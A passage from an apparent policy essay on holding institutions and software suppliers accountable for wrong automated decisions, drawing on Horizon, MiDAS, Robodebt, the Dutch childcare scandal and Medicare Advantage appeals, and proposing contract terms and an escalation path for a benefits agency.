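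According to Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, Fujitsu could read every transaction and held "audit data", a complete record of the keys that staff had pressed in each branch. It could also insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. An inserted transaction would look as if the subpostmaster had made it.

Until about 2017, Fujitsu lacked proper records of how its staff used their most powerful access rights. In February 2019, less than a month before the trial about Horizon's reliability, the Post Office's lawyers were still asking Fujitsu who had been able to do what. According to the emails in Gribben (2019), *Remote access*, Fujitsu replied that staff with access to the underlying infrastructure "did not have the business knowledge to inject transaction data", but that assurance can't replace a log of what those staff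 did.

The Post Office had a contractual right to any information about Horizon that Fujitsu held, but it couldn't open the audit data itself and had to request it from Fujitsu. The contract covered a set number of requests a year, and Fujitsu charged for any more, apparently hundreds of pounds each. In disputes with subpostmasters, the Post Office usually relied on its own management data, which was cheaper but less complete. Fraser noted that some internal documents suggested the charges had discouraged requests. But he didn't accept this as an excuse, and could think of "no sensible reason" not to consult the audit data when a subpostmaster disputed the accounts.

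A dispute over £76.09 at the Lepton branch in October 2012 shows how much the choice of records mattered. The management data indicated that the subpostmaster had reversed a customer's phone bill payment, so the Post Office demanded the money. The subpostmaster paid, but denied reversing it and brought in a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer then checked the audit data and found that the subpostmaster was right. Few people would hire an accountant over £76, and if this subpostmaster hadn't, the Post Office would have kept the money and the error would have gone undiscovered.

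Fujitsu wasn't always a reliable source either. Around 2000, subpostmasters reported "phantom sales" they hadn't made. Fujitsu blamed operator error, even though engineers from Royal Mail, the Post Office's parent company, had seen the sales appear. For the trial, the subpostmasters' IT expert and the Post Office's expert agreed that the Post Office depended on Fujitsu to work out whether a bug had caused a shortfall. Fujitsu produced about 5,000 entries from its log of known errors only after the trial.

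But the Post Office also avoided finding out. An internal report from August 2010 considered an independent review of Horizon. It warned that if the Post Office appeared to doubt its own system, all its prosecutions would have to stop. In July 2016 the chief executive asked for an investigation into an alleged error. A senior colleague set up an urgent review, but told staff to stand down later that day.

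The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, led by Sir Wyn Williams, has published only the first volume of its final report, which appeared in July 2025 and covers the victims' suffering and compensation. In that volume, the inquiry found that some employees of both Fujitsu and the Post Office knew that Horizon Online, the version introduced in 2010, could show gains and losses that weren't real. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", as Payne (2025) reported in *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*. Williams also questioned the assumption that the version still in use is much more robust.

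The other five volumes should explain how this happened and who was to blame. Williams (2026) said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* in July 2026 that they would all appear together and that the work would take some more months. People and organisations criticised in the second and third volumes had already received warning letters, which give them a chance to respond before publication.

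### Michigan's MiDAS system

Michigan's unemployment agency had more direct control over its software than the Post Office did. In October 2013 the agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost about $47 million. FAST Enterprises supplied the main software, SAS Institute supplied the fraud-detection software, and CSG Government Solutions helped manage the project.

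MiDAS compared people's claims with what employers had reported and flagged any differences. It created some of these differences itself by spreading the wages somebody had earned over three months evenly across every week, so that a person who worked in January and claimed benefits in March seemed to have been paid while unemployed. MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. If nobody answered within ten days, it could record a finding of fraud without staff looking at the case. The person then had to repay the benefits with interest, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

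The agency later reviewed the fraud findings from October 2013 to September 2015. Of the 40,195 that MiDAS had made alone, 85% were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. In total, roughly 44,000 findings of fraud were false. These figures are much better evidence than the overturn rates of appeals, because the agency reviewed decisions whether or not anyone had appealed. They don't prove that staff halved the error rate, since the cases that reached staff may have been different to begin with.

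Lawyers for the accused, including a law clinic at the University of Michigan and the Sugar Law Center in Detroit, did the most to expose the problem. Some claimants sued in federal court in 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated findings of fraud that year. The state's auditor general criticised the system in 2016. Meanwhile the penalties went into a fund at the agency, and the fund grew from about $3 million in 2011 to more than $150 million in 2016.

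In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that people could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process under the state constitution. Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million. Claimants had also sued the three firms and several officials in federal court. An appeals court let part of that case continue in 2019, but in 2023 it upheld rulings in the defendants' favour, and no court has held the firms liable.

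Neither scandal involved modern AI. Horizon was an accounting system, and MiDAS followed fixed rules that a programmer could have read. The Post Office could have asked for the keystroke records, and Michigan could have checked a hundred fraud findings by hand in the first month. At an error rate of 85%, a sample of ten would have been enough to reveal the problem. So opacity can't explain why these errors lasted for years, but it would make a similar case harder to resolve today. Even a complete record of what a language model received and wrote may not show why it left something out of a summary.

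### What suppliers disclose when a government asks

Defenders of the deployer's duty recommend that buyers question suppliers before signing a contract. The best recent evidence on how suppliers answer comes from Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026). *Disclosure or Marketing?* examines the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions for suppliers about how a system works, what data it learned from and how well it performs. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, created the form, and more than 300 public bodies have used it.

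The researchers scored 39 completed forms from one (little or no relevant information) to three (substantive information). They also interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies. Suppliers were best at describing what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting full marks. Twenty-two forms got the lowest mark on training data, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one forms contained no test results, though 18 of these included a way of measuring performance without any figures.

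Part of the reason is that the forms serve as advertising. The coalition publishes many of them in a searchable list, where suppliers hoped customers would find them. Small firms worried that competitors could read their answers or get them through freedom of information requests. Some didn't know the answers because they had built their product on another company's model and had no access to its training data. Not every buyer wanted the details. One official told the researchers, "I don't care about the programming," and wanted to know how the product would solve the problem.

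The study measures what suppliers write on a voluntary form that competitors may read, so a firm might well disclose more under a confidential contract. The researchers also volunteered with the coalition, although this doesn't seem to have made them lenient. They advise governments to treat the form as the start of a conversation and to judge quality through audits, trials or their own tests. If the scoring firm claims "high accuracy" for its score on the form, the benefits agency still doesn't know how many of its refusals will be wrong.

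### Trade secrets and the right to an explanation

A supplier that does know the answer may say it is a trade secret. Cobbe, Lee and Singh mention an Australian who couldn't find out how an automated system had calculated a rent subsidy, because the system belonged to another party and was protected as intellectual property. In Europe, a February 2025 ruling made this defence much weaker.

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated CK a poor risk. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, but Dun & Bradstreet refused to explain it fully, citing trade secrets. The dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice as case C-203/22.

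The court held that the firm had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to CK's data, in a way that CK could understand. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but it might be enough to tell CK how much different personal data would have changed the result. If a firm believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person can see. A country can't make trade secrets an automatic exception, as Austrian law largely had.

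An adequate explanation for the applicant at a European version of the benefits agency might be short: "Your score was 83 because our data listed a current job. Without that job it would have been 52, and a refusal needs 80." This would tell the applicant what to dispute, and a competitor would learn almost nothing about the formula. SCHUFA, the German credit agency that withheld its formula's weights, could have given OQ a similar explanation without disclosing those weights.

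However, the right belongs to the person affected, so the ruling doesn't entitle the phone company to anything. It also requires explanations only for automated decisions covered by the GDPR's special rules. And a deployer can't learn from an explanation of one score whether the formula works well for its other applicants. To find that out, it needs a right to the information in its contract.

### Terms that would close the gap

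The benefits agency's contract with the scoring firm would need to cover records of individual decisions, notice of changes, access for audits, help with appeals, the right to suspend the system, and a way to exit the contract. The European Commission has published optional model clauses for public bodies that buy AI, most recently updated in March 2025. Procurement specialists wrote them, drawing on earlier clauses from the city of Amsterdam. The table compares the version for high-risk systems with common terms in standard contracts for cloud and AI services, which vary between suppliers.

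| Term | What the agency needs | EU model clauses | Common supplier terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision records | The version, data and settings behind each score, kept until nobody can appeal any more | The system must keep automatic logs that make its operation traceable | The customer logs its own use, and the supplier may delete its copy within weeks |
| Notice of changes | A warning before each change, and time to compare the old and new versions | The supplier must keep its documentation up to date | The supplier may change the service, and mainly gives notice when it withdraws something |
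| Audit access | Inspection by the agency or an expert it chooses | The supplier must cooperate with audits | Summaries of audits that the supplier commissioned |
| Help with appeals | An explanation of a particular score within days | The supplier must help explain a result, including the main factors and what would have changed it | Technical support, but no help with individual decisions |
| Right to suspend | Permission to stop using the score at once, without a penalty | The supplier must correct faults, but suspension is mostly left to the main contract | The supplier can suspend the customer, who may owe fees even when not using the service |
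| Exit | Old records in a usable form, and help with moving | Some rights over data, with the rest left to the main contract | A short period in which to download data |

The model clauses are strongest on explanations. They require much the same explanation as the court did in CK's case, and they give the public body the right to it. They help much less when the public body wants to end the contract. By design, they omit general matters such as liability and payment, so a public body has to attach them to a main contract. If the supplier wrote that contract, it may contain a low cap on damages and a long minimum term.

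Horizon shows why the contract should set the price of records. Suppose the scoring firm charged $300 for the full record behind a score, and 195 people a month appealed, as in the earlier example. The agency would pay about $700,000 a year, and its managers would soon question whether every appeal needed a full record. A fixed annual fee would remove the incentive to request fewer. The contract should also define which changes the firm must report, because the firm may not count refreshing its data as a change, even though the data was the whole problem for this applicant.

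The right to suspend is useful only if the agency can keep working without the score. It could practise by switching the score off for a day every few months and deciding that day's cases by hand. The agency would also learn how much the score adds.

### What a contract cannot secure

The firms in the FactSheet study that had built on other companies' models could sign a clause about training data, but they couldn't comply with it because they didn't have what they would need to hand over. The agency could require its suppliers to obtain the same rights from their own suppliers. This might work with a data broker, but it is less likely to work with one of the few companies that develop the largest models. More realistically, the agency could require the supplier to use a fixed version of the model and to say in advance when that version will be withdrawn.

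Bargaining power also shifts to the supplier after the sale. According to minutes of a Post Office executive meeting in January 2017, executives expected tough negotiations because the Post Office did "not hold the power", and thought Fujitsu saw the contract as a "cash cow". By then the Post Office had relied on Horizon for 17 years. It could threaten to build an alternative, but both sides knew that would take a long time.

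Evidence is also of little use to an organisation that can't interpret it. Fraser saw no sign that the Post Office's IT department had ever investigated a suspected bug itself, and a 2017 strategy paper recorded a lack of technical competence. A city agency can't employ a specialist for every product it buys. It could share specialists with other cities, or pay an outside expert when several appeals point to the same fault. But it needs at least one person who can tell when a supplier's answer doesn't make sense.

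The hardest problem to fix is an institution's unwillingness to use the powers it has. The Post Office had a contractual right to request evidence from Fujitsu, which most deployers lack, but hardly used it when it mattered. Michigan could switch off its automatic fraud findings but took about two years to do so. Both institutions received money from the people they accused. The subpostmasters had no contract with Fujitsu, so they depended on the Post Office to request evidence that might clear them. A better contract would require the supplier to send the full record of a decision directly to the applicant and the tribunal whenever somebody appeals, even if the deployer doesn't ask for it.

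## Whether correcting one case corrects the system

Suppose the applicant with the outdated job record appeals, the suppliers hand over every record, and a tribunal orders the benefits agency to pay. This helps anyone else only if the agency also corrects the system.

### What appeals and audits can find

Suppose the agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people each month, 2% of them appeal, and 80% of those who appeal win. The 20 appeals correct 16 refusals and leave 984 in place. A better tribunal would hardly help, because even if all 20 people won, 980 would still not get their money. At the same success rate, appeals would correct half of the wrong refusals only if more than 60% of the people affected appealed.

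An audit of randomly chosen refusals doesn't depend on who complains. If 5% of refusals are wrong, the chance that 59 randomly chosen ones are all correct is 0.95^59, or about 5%. So an auditor who checks 59 refusals has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. At half an hour per case, one person could do it in a week.

But one mistake is weak evidence about the error rate. If exactly one of the 59 refusals turned out to be wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.04% and 9%. For this agency, that means anywhere from fewer than ten to about 1,800 wrong refusals a month. A clean sample wouldn't prove the system sound either, since at an error rate of 3%, about one in six samples of this size would contain no wrong refusals. The sample of 2,000 refusals suggested for testing caseworkers would measure the rate fairly well, but somebody would still have to trace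 each wrong refusal to the record, threshold or bad summary that caused it.

Appeals are more useful for finding causes than the figure of 984 suggests. The 16 successful appeals identify more mistakes than an audit of 59 cases, which would typically find about three, and the applicants have already gathered the evidence. If old job records cause 30% of the agency's wrong refusals, about five of the 16 rulings will involve an old job record, and anyone who read the rulings together would probably notice the pattern. An agency can therefore learn of a fault from very few appeals, provided that someone reads the rulings to look for faults and can act on them.

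### Medicare Advantage

The insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans have plenty of rulings to learn from. In 2024 they fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests for advance approval of treatment, or 7.7% of the total, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 80.7% of those, at least in part. That comes to roughly 380,000 reversals, while about 3.6 million denials went unchallenged. (For 2025, insurers had to publish the share of appeals that succeeded but not the number of appeals, so 2024 is the latest year with all three figures.)

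Like other overturn rates, the 80.7% isn't an error rate, and some appeals succeed only because the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time. The trend is more informative. KFF found that insurers overturned more than eight in ten appealed denials every year from 2019 to 2024. If insurers had been using these reversals to improve their initial decisions, one would expect either the overturn rate or the denial rate to fall. But the denial rate was slightly higher in 2024 than in 2022, and people appealed a larger share of denials in 2024 than in 2019.

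The pattern is strongest for stays in skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after leaving hospital. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the health department's inspector general, examined 19 insurers' decisions from June 2024. Patients appealed 18% of denials of these stays, and the insurers overturned 95% of the denials that were appealed. naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that uses the nH Predict program, had an overturn rate of 97%. Out of every 100 denials, about 17 were overturned on appeal and 82 were never appealed. If even a third of those 82 were as weak as the ones patients appealed, more patients lost care they were entitled to than won it back.

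Medicare Advantage insurers may have a reason to reverse denials on appeal without changing how they make initial decisions. If an insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. A reversal there lowers the plan's star rating, a public measure of quality, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). An insurer that expects few appeals can avoid this penalty by approving the patients who appeal, while still denying others on the same grounds. KFF offers this only as a possible explanation, but it suggests that penalizing reversals by an outside reviewer can improve decisions on appeal without improving initial ones.

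The HHS inspector general (OIG) asked CMS, which oversees the plans, to address whatever is going wrong in the first reviews. OIG reported that CMS neither explicitly agreed nor disagreed.

### How Robodebt produced debts

Hundreds of rulings identified the same fault in Australia's Robodebt scheme. The government announced the scheme in the 2015 budget to recover overpaid benefits, and expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported on the scheme in July 2023. The inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains how the scheme worked.

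Australian benefits depend on how much a person earns in each fortnight. Employers told the tax office only what they had paid over a longer period, often the whole year. The Department of Human Services divided that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and correctly declared no income while claiming benefits in the second half. Averaging would assign them A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, so the department would demand repayment of benefits they were entitled to. Michigan's MiDAS system made a similar mistake with quarterly wages.

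The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but it had treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Staff checked about 20,000 files a year and asked employers for details when necessary. Robodebt started with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years and left people to prove that they owed nothing. Some had to find payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Letters went to old addresses, and the department deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off them so that people would respond online. If nobody replied, the software averaged the income and raised a debt, and the department could add a 10% penalty.

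By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online version of the scheme. Families received demands for thousands of dollars, and the first demand sometimes came from a debt collector. The press reported a young man's suicide.

In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had warned the department that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet didn't mention averaging and said no new legislation was necessary.

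### Why hundreds of rulings didn't stop it

Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that the department's method of calculating debts by averaging was unlawful, and did so four more times that year. According to the Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the royal commission counted 431 cases, going back to 2016, in which the tribunal didn't accept a debt calculated this way. In 114 others, the tribunal accepted the method without considering the laws that might make it unlawful.

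When someone won a ruling, the Department of Human Services obeyed it by reconsidering that person's case and looking for other evidence of what they had earned. It left the system unchanged and went on averaging everyone else's income.

Secrecy made this easier, because the tribunal's lower tier held its hearings in private and didn't publish its decisions. Any ruling by the higher tier would have been public, so the department had a reason to accept a loss rather than appeal. It could then start afresh with the next claimant, who had probably never heard of the earlier rulings.

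The departments already had rules that should have prevented this. The law required the head of the Department of Social Services to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions. An agreement between the two departments required Human Services to pass on any ruling that involved a significant error of law or an important question of policy. Human Services thought the rulings were wrong, so it should have passed them on so that Social Services could consider an appeal. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran Human Services' internal reviews, admitted at the royal commission that she had never read a key ruling from 2017, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). This was an accountability sink even though the people affected could appeal and win.

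The ombudsman didn't stop the scheme either. When the ombudsman investigated in early 2017, officials at Social Services handed over their lawyers' 2014 warning but falsely said the process had since changed enough to make it irrelevant. The ombudsman reported in April that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited the report against critics for the next two years.

In mid-2018 one tribunal ruling did reach Social Services, together with an article in which Carney had criticised averaging, and the department asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In August the firm delivered a draft advising that averaging wasn't permissible. Nobody at the department asked for a final version or acted on the draft.

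### How Robodebt ended

Two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised that averaging couldn't establish a debt for someone whose income had varied. The department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge ruled on the method, but it also agreed to ask the Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior lawyer, for an opinion. The opinion arrived in September and went against averaging. In November the government settled the second case, *Amato*, and the court declared that averaged income on its own couldn't prove a debt. Shortly before the settlement became final, the minister announced that the department would stop relying on averaging alone.

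This was 32 months after Carney's first ruling, and most of the harm happened in between. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) records 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards. If the department running the scheme had accepted the early rulings and suspended it, about four-fifths of the reviews would have been avoided.

In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel another A$1.751 billion of debts. The number of people who received refunds was nearly 900 times the number of rulings in which the tribunal had rejected averaging.

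Compensation for the distress took longer. According to Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, Katherine Prygodicz led a class action after the government twice pursued a debt of more than A$14,000, and she is one of about 125,000 people who will share the latest settlement. The first settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022. Prygodicz's lawyers challenged it in 2024, and the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The latest settlement averages A$3,800 per person. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the savings it was meant to make.

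The royal commission found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. It referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report that commission published in March 2026, found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials at Social Services in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for cabinet, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Scott Morrison, who had authorised work on the proposal as minister and later became prime minister. The anti-corruption commission didn't refer anyone for prosecution, because key admissions made to its investigators aren't admissible in a criminal trial.

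Several of the reforms concern whether a ruling in one case leads to a correction of the system. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, identify tribunal decisions that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish such decisions and that a public body monitor and audit automated decision-making. The government accepted every recommendation, some only in principle, but declined a closing suggestion to end the special freedom of information exemption for cabinet documents.

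A new tribunal replaced the old one in 2024. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the recommended changes to the budget process and to how agencies respond to the ombudsman are also in place. Publishing rulings is probably the most useful of these reforms, because a claimant's lawyer can find and use a published ruling whether or not the department cooperates. A duty to tell senior officials about important rulings, by contrast, resembles the one that Human Services ignored.

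### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, appeals often failed to correct even the individual case. The Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefit, wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over several years. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) notes that the authority's risk-scoring algorithm counted foreign or dual nationality as a sign of risk. But a strict reading of the law caused much of the harm. Parents who couldn't document a small part of their childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros.

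The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted that reading until October 2019. A parent with good evidence and a sympathetic judge could therefore still lose. The court's new reading applied to every similar case, and the court later acknowledged that it should have acted sooner. A parliamentary inquiry found in December 2020 that the courts, ministers, parliament and the tax authority had all failed the parents, and the government resigned the following month.

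The Dutch government then offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. Parents who had lost more could ask for an assessment of their actual losses, such as a house or a job, and many have waited years for one. Australia could refund averaged debts in bulk because officials only had to identify the debts that relied on averaging, but the Dutch government has had to reconstruct what happened to each family. If an institution is slow to correct a system, the harm spreads from the original payment into the rest of people's lives and becomes much harder to repair.

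### How institutions contain a challenge

Institutions can protect a system by conceding a single case. Pi and colleagues studied 43 disputes over AI and other automated systems and found that institutions often deny responsibility, play down the harm, restrict who can complain, defend the technology or keep information secret. Institutions also offer small concessions and delay larger ones.

Several of these tactics appeared in a dispute over software that Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. Nearly half of the recipients had their hours cut substantially, while officials pointed out that others had gained hours. The state made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but resisted a wider audit. It also argued that people had to finish the agency's own appeals process before going to court. The Arkansas Supreme Court rejected that argument, which would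 have let the agency delay any challenge to the software while it handled appeals one at a time. The state eventually abandoned the system.

Idaho's formula for setting disabled people's care budgets has been in dispute for fourteen years. The state called the formula a trade secret, so the plaintiffs argued instead that people had no fair way to challenge the cuts. They won a replacement in 2017, but the state still hadn't fully introduced it by 2026. When a court orders an institution to correct a system, somebody may therefore need to check years later that the institution has complied.

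By contrast, the UK government introduced and dropped an algorithm for grading school-leaving exams in the same year, 2020. Pi and colleagues attribute quick outcomes like this one to visible harm, a clear culprit and an easy alternative. Here the alternative was the grades teachers had already proposed. Students also received their results on the same day and could compare them, whereas the benefits agency's applicants get their letters separately and have no obvious way to find one another.

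The 43 disputes all attracted public attention, and the researchers chose them for variety. They show which tactics institutions use but not how common each one is, and they leave out any institution that quietly fixed a fault after its first complaint.

### The case that individual appeals lead to reform

Defenders of individual appeals can point to Robodebt as well. The declaration that ended averaging came from one person's dispute over one debt. It led to refunds for people who had never complained, including many who did not know that the government had calculated their debts unlawfully. One of the unpublished rulings also helped prompt the Clayton Utz advice. On this view, the number of people who win appeals is a poor measure of what appeals achieve, because a single case can set a precedent, attract publicity or start a class action.

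This is a strong reply, and it shows that appeals can correct systems. But the *Amato* case differed from the tribunal's cases because it took place in a public court and the lawyers asked for a ruling on the method itself. The class action, which claimants filed on the day the minister announced the end of averaging, then made the government face the cost of all the debts together. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the claim for unjust enrichment, and the refunds followed.

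An institution can often prevent a precedent by settling the strongest cases, as the department tried to do in *Masterton*. A claimant who owes A$2,000 has good reason to accept the government's offer to cancel the debt, which is a complete victory for the claimant but leaves the system unchanged. It is therefore unwise to rely on claimants to bring about reform, although some will continue their cases for the sake of other people.

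Publicity about the scheme's faults depended partly on chance, which a system for correcting them shouldn't rely on. Carney's appointment to the tribunal wasn't renewed in September 2017, and he told The Canberra Times that he was "actually pleased" because he could criticise the scheme in public months earlier than he otherwise would have. The royal commission didn't find enough evidence to infer that the government had ended his appointment to avoid scrutiny.

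### What evidence would settle the question

No one has published figures on how often a reversal leads an institution to change the system. Medicare Advantage insurers don't have to give reasons for overturning denials, as KFF notes, so outsiders can't tell whether a denial came from a missing document or a faulty rule. CMS expects to require figures for each type of service from 2027, which would at least show where reversals are concentrated, but KFF expects the data to take several more years to appear.

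For each successful appeal, institutions would need to publish what caused the wrong decision, what they changed as a result, when they changed it, and how many earlier cases they reopened. At 16 reversals a month, the benefits agency would have 192 to classify in a year. If about 58 of them involved old job records, the agency could stop the software from using any record more than six months old and reopen past refusals that had relied on such records.

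The agency would then have to check whether the change worked. Removing the 30% of wrong refusals that old job records cause should reduce the error rate from 5% to 3.5%. Checking 3,000 random refusals from before the change and 3,000 from after would give about an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. The number of appeals would be a poor substitute, since it might fall only because people had given up.

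Even a clear improvement wouldn't prove that appeals had caused it, since the agency might have found the fault through an audit or a newspaper story. To test whether appeals lead to improvement, similar agencies could classify their reversals in the same way, and a randomly chosen half could send their managers a monthly summary of the causes. If error rates fell faster in those agencies, the summaries would be the likely reason. If they didn't, the agencies would need to find out whether managers had ignored the summaries or had lacked the power to act on them.

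## How an escalation path with real authority works

An institution doesn't have to choose one of the five candidates, because they can do different things. The benefits agency can answer to the applicant, a reviewer can reopen the case, a named official can suspend the software, the suppliers can repair their parts of it, and an outside body can overrule the agency. An escalation path connects them by giving each complaint a fixed route to someone who can act on it.

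Large institutions have for years followed the steps for correcting a decision in one person's case, with American health insurers the main example. Most of the steps for correcting the system itself are still proposals. The table describes a full path for the benefits agency. The main time limits for individual cases come from existing rules, and the rest are suggestions.

| Step | Who acts | What they may change | Time limit | Record kept | Basis |
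|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The agency | Nothing yet | With the refusal | The letter, the score, and the data and versions behind it | Mostly practice |
| Single contact point | The appeals desk | It can open a case but can't redirect one to a supplier | 180 days for the applicant to ask | Case number and date | Practice |
| Freeze | The appeals desk | Debts, penalties and use of the disputed record | Same day, until the case closes | What is on hold, and since when | Partly practice |
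| New decision | A reviewer with no part in the first one | The applicant's result | 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent | The reviewer's own view, the evidence and the cause of any mistake | Practice |
| Missed deadline | The case software | Who decides | The next day | The date and the reason for the delay | Practice |
| Stop | The director of claims | All or part of the system | One working day after a trigger | The trigger, and the reasons for stopping or continuing | Proposal |
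| Request to the supplier | The contract manager | The supplier must correct its own data or formula | Five working days for records | The request and the reply | Proposal |
| Search | An analyst | Nothing, but the director receives the list | 30 days | The search terms and the cases found | Proposal |
| Reopening and repayment | Reviewers, on the director's order | Every affected case | 60 days | Old result, new result and amount paid | Done after scandals, rarely as routine |
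| Outside appeal | A tribunal | The result, with binding force | The agency pays within 72 hours of losing | A published ruling | Mostly practice |

### From the refusal letter to a new decision

In its letter of 3 March, the agency accepts responsibility for the refusal, names the director of claims as the official in charge, and says it relied on a 14-month-old job record from the data broker. In *Arguing with AI*, Diakopoulos (2026) distinguishes an explanation, which gives the facts behind a decision, from a justification, which gives the reasons those facts should lead to it. The applicant needs the explanation, because the job on record has ended. Someone whose bank deposits were loans from a sister needs the justification, because the deposits are real and the dispute is about whether they count as income.

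American employers' health plans already have to provide most of this. Federal regulations, as published in the eCFR, require a plan that upholds a refusal to give the specific reason and the plan provision behind it, supply any internal rule it relied on, and offer free copies of the relevant records. The appeal must go to a "named fiduciary", a person or body identified in the plan's documents that must act in the members' interest. Putting an official's name in every refusal letter would go slightly beyond these requirements.

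People have 60 days to object to a decision about Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for people with little money (eCFR's *How to request reconsideration*), 65 days in Medicare Advantage (CMS's *Reconsideration by the Medicare Advantage (Part C) Health Plan*) and 180 days in employers' health plans. The benefits agency should allow the longest of these, since someone who has just lost a job may also be moving house.

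When the applicant phones the appeals desk on 9 March, the desk can't excuse itself by saying the broker made the mistake. Medicare Advantage insurers are already subject to a similar rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Timeframes and responsibility for reconsiderations*. If an insurer needs records from a doctor outside its network for an urgent appeal, it must ask for them within 24 hours, and it remains responsible for meeting the deadline even if the doctor doesn't reply. The insurer can extend the deadline by up to 14 days if the patient asks or if the delay is in the patient's interest, for example because further evidence might reverse the refusal.

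The freeze protects this applicant less than someone who already receives a benefit and, under *Goldberg v. Kelly*, keeps it until a hearing. The desk can still stop the agency from imposing a penalty for "undeclared income" or passing the accusation to other departments. It can also mark the job record as disputed, so that no other decision relies on it. In Europe, the GDPR already lets people demand a similar restriction while an organisation checks a contested fact. These measures don't give the applicant money for rent, so an applicant in serious difficulty needs a fast decision. Medicare Advantage insurers must decide urgent requests within 72 hours and can't refuse the fast track if a doctor asks for it. The benefits agency could likewise guarantee a fast decision to applicants who have an eviction notice.

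On 20 March a reviewer reads the dismissal letter and the bank statements, writes down a conclusion, and only then looks at the score. The reviewer approves the claim 11 days after the phone call, and nobody has needed to understand the formula. In employers' health plans, the reviewer can't be the person who made the first decision or that person's subordinate, and must not defer to the first decision. That is close to the independence rule that the securities industry opposed in Colorado, so a large appeals process can evidently run under such a rule.

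The reviewer should keep the original decision and add the corrected evidence, the reason for the correction and the new result. *Distance from the Truth* (2026) recommends this in its proposal for how financial firms could vet merchants. If the reviewer overwrote the original decision, nobody could later discover that the agency had relied on a job that no longer existed.

### Deadlines that move the case by themselves

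Suppose the reviewer is off sick and the file sits untouched until 8 April, 30 days after the phone call. In an ordinary complaints process, the applicant would have to call again. Under the Medicare Advantage rule, an insurer that misses its deadline has legally upheld its own refusal and must send the file to an independent reviewer, so it can't keep a case by ignoring it. It has 24 hours to send urgent cases. Medicare's drug plans must forward late urgent cases too, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2022).

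When the insurer upholds a refusal on time, the case also goes automatically to the independent reviewer. If the insurer dismisses an appeal without deciding it, the patient can ask the independent reviewer to examine the dismissal (CMS's *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)*). If the reviewer reverses a refusal of treatment, the insurer generally has 72 hours to authorise the treatment, according to the Code of Federal Regulations.

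The benefits agency could copy all of this, with a tribunal as the outside body. Anyone who loses there should be able to go to court, as Social Security claimants in the United States can.

These rules date from 1998, and they have not made insurers' first decisions reliable. The automatic steps begin only after a person appeals once, and nearly nine in ten people don't appeal. The rules also don't require anyone to ask why the first decision was wrong.

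### When to stop the system

The reviewer records the cause of the mistake, such as an out-of-date job record. One such record could be bad luck, but if three successful appeals in a month have the same cause, staff check 50 recent refusals that share it.

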